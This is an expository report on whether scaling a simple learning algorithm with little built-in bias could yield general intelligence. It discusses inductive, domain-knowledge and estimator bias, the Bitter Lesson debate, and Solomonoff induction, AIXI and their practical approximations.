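# Whether scaling a simple, unbiased core learning algorithm can yield general intelligence

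## The question and the meanings of "unbiased"

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from data, or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules of the task. The program changes itself according to a fixed rule, called its core learning algorithm. That rule is often short. A few pages of mathematics describe the procedure that sets the billions of adjustable numbers in today's largest language models.

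Some researchers conclude that a simple learning algorithm, with hardly anything about the world built into it, would become generally intelligent if it ran with enough computation, because its errors are mostly noise and noise averages away. Evolution offers some support for this view, since a simple procedure of variation and selection produced the human brain, though it took far longer than any laboratory experiment could. Critics reply that the successes supporters cite involve a good deal of human design, which is easy to overlook because it is in the data or the shape of the network. Much of the disagreement depends on what "unbiased" means, since the word has at least three technical meanings and an algorithm can be unbiased in one sense but heavily biased in another.

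### General intelligence

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and report that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions differ in emphasis. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, stress breadth of ability, defining an AGI as one that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide that proficiency into ten equally weighted components, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% for long-term storage.

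Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data can produce any level of skill. This applies to scaling because, for some tasks, computation can generate the training data and so produce skill in the same way.

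A workable definition is that a system has general intelligence if it can perform the cognitive tasks that a well-educated adult can, and can learn new ones its makers did not prepare it for. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes and leave the mechanism open. This report must do the same, because requiring a particular mechanism would settle the question about simple algorithms in advance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the use of humans as the standard, treating human abilities as a rather narrow part of the space of possible tasks. It proposes adaptation to useful tasks, human or not, as a better goal.

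### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Layers of units feed one another until the last layer gives an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step the other way and then repeats:

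θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. Large systems usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples rather than computing it over all their data. The estimate is noisy but correct on average over the possible batches.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without correct answers. The agent, which is the program that learns, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that may stay at zero for long stretches. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward that follows an action, often with later rewards discounted:

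G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

The goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return, which is the return averaged over all the randomness involved. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work out which of its many actions were responsible for the outcome. This is called the credit assignment problem. Policy gradient methods use trials to estimate how to change the policy's parameters to raise expected return. Many systems also learn a value function, which predicts the return from a given situation.

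### Three meanings of "unbiased"

The first meaning concerns preferences among hypotheses. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* follows Tom Mitchell's 1980 work in treating bias as any reason for choosing one generalization over another besides its fit with the observed examples. This is now usually called inductive bias. For example, a learner that tries small decision trees before large ones has an inductive bias towards small trees.

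Every useful learner has an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose an object has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible objects, and a learner has seen the correct label for seven of them. Two labelling rules fit everything it has seen, one that assigns "yes" to the eighth object and one that assigns "no". A learner with no preference between these rules can only guess, and more computation does not help because the seven labels do not determine the eighth. The No Free Lunch theorems generalize this point.

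In its second meaning, "unbiased" describes a system without domain knowledge, which is what people know about a particular task and write in by hand, such as the value of a rook in chess or the phonemes of English. Domain knowledge is a narrower category than inductive bias. For example, a preference for small decision trees is an inductive bias, but it contains no knowledge of chess or speech.

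Statisticians use "unbiased" in a third way, for an estimate that is right on average. Dietterich and Kong define estimator bias for learning algorithms by imagining the same algorithm trained on many separate training sets of the same size. The bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth, and the variance is the spread of the individual predictions around that average. If the truth is a sine wave and the algorithm can only fit straight lines, even the average of a million fitted lines will miss every bump.

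The word has other uses too. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) surveys them and proposes a taxonomy that covers both the technical senses and the discriminatory systems described in news reports. Advocates of simple algorithms are not referring to fairness to people when they use the word "unbiased".

Domain knowledge is one kind of inductive bias, so a learner with no inductive bias has no domain knowledge either. Otherwise, none of the three kinds of unbiasedness guarantees another. For example, a physicist can estimate the strength of gravity, g, by fitting the formula d = ½gt² to noisy measurements of a falling ball. The formula is domain knowledge, and it rules out nearly every other relation between distance and time. Yet the least-squares estimate of g has no estimator bias, provided the times are exact and the errors in distance average to zero. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, finds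 the same in a model where a learner must guess a string of binary digits. A learner with a maximally strong and correct inductive bias has zero estimator bias and zero variance. A learner with no inductive bias copies its training data, in which noise has flipped each digit with probability p, so its average guess for each digit is off by p.

The nearest-neighbour algorithm gives each new case the label of the most similar case in its memory. Its only domain knowledge is the choice of similarity measure, and it has a weak but definite inductive bias, the assumption that similar cases have the same label. Dietterich and Kong tested it on an artificial problem with six classes and 22,801 test points. It made 2,074 errors on average, of which only 377 were systematic, meaning that most of the training sets led to the same mistake. The other 1,697 came from variance. C4.5, a program that builds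 decision trees, made 2,834 errors on the same problem, of which 1,788 were systematic.

The claim about simple unbiased algorithms is therefore false if "unbiased" is taken literally in the first sense. The defensible version requires an inductive bias weak and general enough to suit many kinds of task, little or no domain knowledge, and estimates whose errors shrink as the system gathers more samples.

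### What averaging can do

The appeal to computation rests on a short piece of algebra. Let a method produce N independent estimates of some quantity, each with bias b and standard deviation σ, and take their average. The average misses the truth by b plus a random part whose own mean is zero. When one squares this and takes the expected value, the cross term vanishes. The variance of an average of N independent samples is σ²/N, so

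mean squared error = b² + σ²/N

More samples reduce the second term as far as anyone likes. They leave the first untouched.

For example, method A might have no bias and a standard deviation of 10, and method B might have a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Samples averaged (N) | Error of A (100/N) | Error of B (1 + 1/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
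| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0001 |

With a single sample, B is fifty times better. The two tie at N = 99, and at 10,000 samples A is about a hundred times better. A researcher should therefore choose B if they have little computation, but A if they expect computation to become plentiful. This is the simplest form of the argument for unbiased methods. The number of samples at which the two tie depends heavily on the size of the bias. If B's bias were 0.1, A would need 9,900 samples to match B.

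RL has real examples of both methods. A program can estimate the return that follows a move by playing the game to its end and recording the result. This estimate is right on average but varies a lot from game to game. The program can also look only a few moves ahead and fill in the rest from its own value function, which is called bootstrapping. The second estimate varies less but includes any error in the value function. That error may shrink as training improves the value function, so a bias like B's need not stay at 1. Similarly, C4.5's systematic errors fell as Dietterich and Kong gave it larger training sets and it built larger trees. The two kinds of method can also work together. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems, from companies to multicellular life, in which a slow method that works on true outcomes keeps a faster and possibly biased one in check.

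All of this requires independent samples. *Don't just debias* argues that, in everyday forecasting, high variance hardly matters to someone who can collect many independent estimates, but can matter as much as bias to someone who has only one. Even slight dependence limits the benefit of averaging. If every pair of A's samples has a correlation of 0.01, the error of A's average becomes 1 + 99/N, which never falls below B's unchanged error of 1 + 1/N. Dietterich and Kong met this limit in practice when they drew 200 resampled versions of one training set, grew a tree from each and let the trees vote. Errors from variance fell from 1,046 to 581, a useful gain but far short of a 200-fold reduction, because all the trees came from the same few examples. Systematic errors rose from 1,788 to 2,067.

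Language models face the problem on a larger scale. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the supply of text at 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked how far computation alone could lower the loss. They trained several networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, then averaged their predictions. The avoidable part of the loss fell roughly as 1/K for K networks, as the formula suggests, and the total loss approached a floor of 3.34. Better settings for the individual networks lowered that floor to 3.27. Though both floors are extrapolations from small numbers of networks, they are lower than the 3.43 the team predicted for a single network of unlimited size. Making the networks larger as well as more numerous lowers the loss somewhat further, but that curve also levels off. Further improvement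 requires better algorithms or more text, and text is scarce. Kim and colleagues cite growth of 3% a year for web data, against a fourfold yearly growth in the computation that developers use for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Computation therefore helps most where it can produce fresh samples. A computer that knows the rules of chess can keep generating new games, but it cannot generate new measurements of a patient's blood or new facts about a country it has never read about. Averaging makes an estimate of the gradient more exact, but even an exact gradient gives only the direction that reduces the loss from the current parameters. Whether following it leads to general intelligence depends on the network, the loss and the tasks.

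### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument for general methods is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible continuations, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though its programs also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but have since replaced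 them with neural networks that assume little more than convolution and a few invariances.

Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but a researcher in the middle of a project treats the available amount as constant, which makes built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. This knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add. Later, progress levels off, and the hand-made parts get in the way of methods that could use more computation. Search and learning are the two techniques that appear to scale without limit. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, whose complexity is endless, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can."

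This thesis concerns domain knowledge, not estimator bias, and "general" does not mean "simple". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the field does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle. Prior knowledge and learning conflict in practice because people who are fond of existing knowledge tend to neglect learning.

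The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. His first example is convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that it can recognize an object wherever it appears. People designed it that way because learning this from scratch would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, design the training procedure, label huge data sets and build chips for particular kinds of network. Brooks also points to what the networks still lack. One mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know that stop signs are red. He wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including electricity. The computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts,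 compared with 20 for a human brain.

The historical record supports Brooks more than Sutton's summary of it suggests. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million positions a second, but Michael Nielsen points out that it also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature concerned rooks behind pawns that could capture, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that on the computers of that year, a program that learned chess purely from self-play would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

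The evidence from language models is more evenly split between the two camps. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that these models contain none of the grammatical parsers and logical forms on which AI researchers spent much of the late twentieth century. This clearly supports Sutton's case against one kind of built-in knowledge. But the text they learn from is human knowledge, and ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* identifies this as a gap in Sutton's original argument, which covers what researchers know but not what the writers of the training data know. Game data can be generated automatically, but someone has to write good text. Developers of recent models rely on human knowledge more deliberately. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors and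 other experts for worked examples of their reasoning. Millidge compares this practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders wrote specialists' rules directly into code. Sutton accepts much of this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he counts language models as evidence both for the lesson, because they absorbed so much computation, and against relying on human knowledge, because the internet is finite.

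Brooks's argument also has a weakness, because he lists the places where human design remains without considering how much each one contributes. Convolution is a single assumption that applies to every photograph, whereas Deep Blue's features applied only to chess. If engineers replace thousands of rules for single tasks with one architecture that covers thousands of tasks, the human contribution has shrunk relative to the result, though not to zero. Brooks also warned that a slowdown in chip improvement would undercut Sutton's argument. The growth in training computation that Kim and colleagues cite counts against that warning so far, although much of the growth came from larger budgets, and Brooks did complain about the expense.

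A theoretical result helps show when each of them is right. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves, within a formal model of learning, that conceptual knowledge makes up for scarce data and loses its value once data are abundant. The pattern resembles that of methods A and B, with built-in knowledge in the place of B. The result also sharpens Nielsen's objection that a promise about what will win "ultimately" gives no date. The tie comes at 99 samples in the worked example, but nobody can determine the number in advance for protein folding or household robots. A decline in the value of domain knowledge also does not imply that one general system will handle everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* accepts Sutton's lesson but still predicts that a system that concentrates on proteins will fold them better than a general one, however little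 its designers know about proteins.

### Four points for every case

Eight cases are relevant to the claim. They range from a mathematical ideal of induction, through game-playing programs and language models, to the human brain and agents that would learn from experience alone. The same four questions apply to each case.

1. What did people, or evolution, build in? The answer has to cover data, architecture, reward and simulator as well as explicit rules, or Brooks's objection goes unanswered.
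2. What estimator bias remained? A system can begin with no domain knowledge and still train towards targets that are wrong on average.
3. What did added computation buy? It may have reduced noise, supplied fresh experience, allowed a larger network or deeper search, or merely reworked the same data.
4. How general was the result? Superhuman play at one game, good performance across many familiar tasks and the ability to learn an unfamiliar one are different achievements, and only the last two together would meet the definition of general intelligence.

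## Universal induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are the purest candidates for a simple, general learning algorithm, but they exist only in theory. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, makes predictions by treating every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds a rule for choosing actions. Each takes only a line or two of mathematics, contains no domain knowledge and assumes unlimited computation, so studying them can show what a general learner would still lack without computational limits.

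### Why a learner needs a bias

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a No Free Lunch theorem by counting. Let an unknown function assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and let a learner see the outputs for m of those inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so k^(n − m) functions fit the data. For any single unseen input, each possible output is given by exactly k^(n − m − 1) of these functions, so the data provide no reason to prefer one output over another.

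Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers agrees with about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x fits. But if the arithmetic wraps around after 18, f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well and gives 9.

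Coming from a small family of functions is not enough to justify the first guess over its rival. Learning theory recommends small families because a rule from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, and there are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ in this setting, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the rival also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Although that family looks contrived, nothing in the three observations counts against it. Always preferring low degrees would not be safe either, since that rule does badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people also find simple.

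As with the eight objects earlier, a learner without a preference can only guess, however fast its computer. Past experience cannot supply the missing preference on its own. Suppose the learner has already solved many problems, and a straight line was right every time. Ebtekar and colleagues number every possible function, so the series of problems is itself a function from each problem's position to the number of its solution. The same count then applies to this function, and every solution to the next problem is consistent with the record. Hansen (2017) had made this point informally in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that learning to learn only moves the problem to a higher level of abstraction. The limit also applies to natural selection in a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, where creatures that compute functions drawn evenly from all possible ones survive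 the fourth test no more often than chance, however strictly the first three tests selected them.

The no free lunch theorem treats every function as equally likely, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the real world favors structured ones. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible, and at most one random string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on real tables and images, they could use the networks to compress the labels, often to far below the size that random labels would need. A learner that prefers compressible patterns may therefore succeed in the real world, though it no longer treats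 all functions as equally likely.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction turns that preference into a rule for prediction. It needs a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, as an ordinary laptop could if it had unlimited memory. Suppose someone writes the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Most such programs do nothing useful, but a few print something orderly. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines M(x) as the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x:

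M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that the coin flips spell out that program. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The prediction is a weighted average over all the programs that have reproduced the data so far, and a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length.

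For example, suppose the data consist of "01" repeated fifty times. A program that prints "01" forever fits them, and so does one that prints "01" fifty times and then only zeros. If the second program is 20 bits longer because it has to specify when to stop printing "01", it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recommend the method as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general.

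The guarantee behind it is short enough to derive, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, does. Let a mixture ξ combine predictors ν₁, ν₂ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The probability that the mixture gives to any data x is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

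The left side is the mixture's total log loss, the sum of its penalties for giving low probability to what happened. This loss exceeds predictor i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, however long the data run. If wᵢ = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the predictor's program in bits, the bound is ℓ bits. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

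If a computable process generates the data, a similar bound applies to the predicted probabilities. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, state it for a true source μ:

expected sum of (true probability − predicted probability)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 693 over all time, so their average over the first n predictions is at most 693/n. In statistical terms, the method's estimates are initially biased towards simple sources, but this bias fades as data arrive. Computation is unlimited in this setting, so only more data can reduce the remaining error.

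The bound assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that apply to statisticians.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

A predictor only watches, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. AIXI therefore combines Solomonoff's mixture with planning. At time t it chooses the action

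aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over oₜrₜ … max over aₜ₊ₘ of Σ over oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ of [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q ranges over the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each program q is a candidate for the whole environment. U is the universal computer, which takes q and a series of actions a and returns observations o and rewards r. A program counts only if it reproduces the agent's entire history as well as the particular future under consideration, and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)).
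- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until m steps ahead.
- The sums average over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at its step. They alternate because the agent will see each result before it has to act again.
- The outermost "argmax" returns the best action itself, where "max" would return its value.

The formula needs no separate learning rule, because AIXI learns by eliminating programs that no longer agree with its history, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. The same work predicts that AIXI will master any learnable task, "likely better so than any other unbiased agent". "Unbiased" here must mean without knowledge of the particular environment. This restriction is important because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, agents with prior knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth,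 and nobody would want to be a passenger in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to measure intelligence, which they took to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ over ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here ν ranges over all computable environments, V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π in environment ν on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the environment's weight, for instance 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this sum. The measure is broader than any definition based on human abilities, but it weights environments differently. Any single environment that takes a long program to describe, such as an office full of English speakers, adds almost nothing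 to the score.

The formula's shortness can also be misleading. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory forum essay, distinguishes a single general method from an ensemble of many narrow ones, and classes AIXI as an ensemble. The last sum contains every specialized program anyone could write, from chess engines to weather models. AIXI is simple because it refers to all these programs at once and leaves finding the right one to computation.

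### The choice of reference machine

AIXI contains no domain knowledge, but it has a strong inductive bias that depends on the choice of universal computer. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another, so the ranking of programs by length varies with the machine. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can simulate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so the complexity of a string differs between two machines by at most a constant. For pure prediction, changing the machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors.

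The constant can be arbitrarily large, though. Sterkenburg points out that for any given finite sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two such machines assign to it can take any value. One could build a universal machine whose shortest program computes the odd cubic from the 19-value example, and on that machine the "simple" prediction would be 9.

The consequences are much worse for agents, as Leike and Hutter show with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as always turning left, and define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. This environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. While the agent conforms, both predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weight. Any deviation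 has an expected value below ε, so the agent turns left as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, an expected one per cent of the maximum reward is enough to keep it turning left. This prior does not exclude the ordinary mixture either, since programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic AIXI that looks more than one step ahead can get only a third of the bits right in a prediction task where coin flips would get half. They also show that, whichever machine defines the Legg-Hutter measure, AIXI with some other machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure is defined with a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment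 and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes the alternatives.

A dogmatic agent fails because it explores too little. More computation would not help, since AIXI already has an infinite amount. A predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine one picks. But it has to try actions that its existing evidence indicates are very probably harmful or dangerous.

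Another remedy would be to find a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. One can also require a short interpreter to and from some agreed machine, but then someone has to choose that machine.

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes anything. The derivation of the bound used only the fact that every predictor has some positive weight, so any positive weights would have led to eventual success. The mathematics therefore supports giving every hypothesis some weight, but it does not show that simpler ones are more likely to be true. He is right about eventual success. But the bound on error is log₂(1/w), which grows as the weight w shrinks. The weights of infinitely many programs must add up to no more than 1, so nearly all of them must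 be tiny, and someone still has to choose which programs get larger ones.

### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism, granting that without a fixed language, "simplicity" can describe any preference. They respond by giving up on an absolute standard and favouring accessible predictors, meaning those that are easy to specify given the information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. Shakespeare's *Hamlet*, for instance, is long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and only a one-line command on a computer with internet access. Someone who knows where to find a copy needs just the title.

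In the formal version, the universal computer has a second input, q, which holds the background information. One can think of it as a snapshot of the web. The mixture, now written M^q, gives weight to short programs that can look things up in q. The choice of machine then matters less, because q can contain interpreters for every language the learner has. For any data x and any rival predictor with code p, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

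loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant

The loss is again log loss. MI^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information, roughly the number of bits by which p would shorten the description of x, given q. The proof compares the rival with a universal mixture that has access to the rival's code. This mixture does at least as well as the rival, up to the constant, and its advantage over M^q comes only from the information p contains about x.

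A rival can therefore beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data. A program containing the winning numbers of next week's lottery, six out of 49, would gain about 24 bits, while one containing random digits would gain almost nothing, however long it was. A second theorem covers rivals that a short program produces from q and some coin flips. Their expected mutual information with the data is at most about the length of that program, so an engineer who works from the same background information cannot expect to create a much better predictor.

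This is a stronger position than the older bound provided, because that bound depended on the complexity of the world, which nobody can limit in advance. People can say something about which alternative predictors are accessible to them. The theorem guarantees that none of these will do much better than M^q, though M^q may still predict poorly.

The theorem also has limits that matter for general intelligence. It applies to log loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If one counts mistakes instead, an adversary who knows the predictor can make it wrong every time by choosing the opposite bit, while one of two constant rules, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural but have no general bound for this case. The theorem covers prediction and not the choice of actions,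 so it does not protect an agent from a dogmatic prior. It also ignores running time.

The reply keeps the algorithm simple by putting the knowledge in q. A learner whose q is the web has a very general rule and an enormous amount of built-in human knowledge. Still, the framework helps to separate knowledge that people worked out by reasoning, which computation can replace, from knowledge they learned by observation, which it cannot. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation, a learner limited to the information of 1960 could in principle derive much of today's machine learning code. Perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. But no amount of computation would have given either of them the data from modern telescopes or later trends in the arts.

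### What finite computation can reach

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more.

A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a cleverer algorithm would not remove the obstacle. Sterkenburg's version starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so another program can predict every bit perfectly, but the predictor itself never learns it. Every learning algorithm that can actually run therefore fails to learn some computable sequence, even with unlimited time and data.

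One can still approximate the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a scheme that runs all programs in parallel and gives each initial segment of n bits a share 2^(−n) of the computing time. It can compete with any short and fast predictor, but the slowdown is exponential in the predictor's length, with a factor of about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. Slow programs are out of reach, even short ones. Among the simplest kind of computing machine with five internal states, the one that runs longest before stopping takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine stops only after a number of steps far too large to write out in digits.

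Sterkenburg also objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Calling a system an approximation therefore conveys little unless one also fixes the machine. Every approximation also loses the universal reliability that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, searches programs shorter than *l* bits that take less than *t* steps per cycle, and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on future reward. It is optimal within those limits, but each additional bit in *l* doubles the number of programs. Veness and colleagues judge such algorithms impractical in general.

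Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that runs on a desktop workstation. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and gave smaller trees more weight. They also replaced the full calculation over possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them and spends more time on the promising ones. The agent started without the rules of any game and had to learn them from actions, observations and rewards.

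They tested it on nine small problems. On eight of them, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a version of poker with three cards, it came close to optimal play. It also matched or beat two other general learning programs wherever the team could run them. It needed a lot of experience to do this, with 500,000 cycles of action and observation for noughts and crosses and five million for the poker game.

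The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze but received only 16 bits of information at a time, which covered adjacent walls, ghosts in its line of sight, nearby food and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and with more simulated futures per move.

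Deeper search made a large difference where the task required planning. In one problem, the agent had to listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up before opening a door. Tree search earned 3.97 points per cycle, while a shallower method with the same number of simulations earned −0.97. On the other seven small problems, the shallower method did about as well as tree search.

The same program learned all nine problems, which is evidence of generality on a small scale. But Veness and colleagues set the memory length, planning horizon and exploration schedule separately for different problems, and they had to add random exploration by hand. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. More computation alone would not have changed that, because replacing all programs with suffix trees had brought back a bias, restricting the agent to patterns in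 a limited stretch of recent bits.

### Neural networks and the preference for simplicity

Neural networks handle images and sound very well, so it would be significant if they approximated universal induction. Goldblum and colleagues present some of the best evidence that they do. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the result to convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption is useless for a table, yet the networks generalized well. A mathematical bound based only on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

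In another experiment, they measured how much probability the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Because GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. It too produced repetitive strings far more often than irregular ones, so at least part of the preference comes from the architecture, though training strengthened it.

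Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems. They add that human design contributes surprisingly little information, since a nearly state-of-the-art vision model fits into 280 characters of code. This partly answers the complaint that architectures hide a great deal of human knowledge, but the code is that short because it calls on a large software library, which the character count leaves out.

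It is less clear whether this preference is Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg examines *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which sampled the weights of simple networks at random and recorded which yes-or-no functions the networks computed. Functions became exponentially rarer as their complexity increased, according to a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to treat one compression method as a stand-in for the universal prior.

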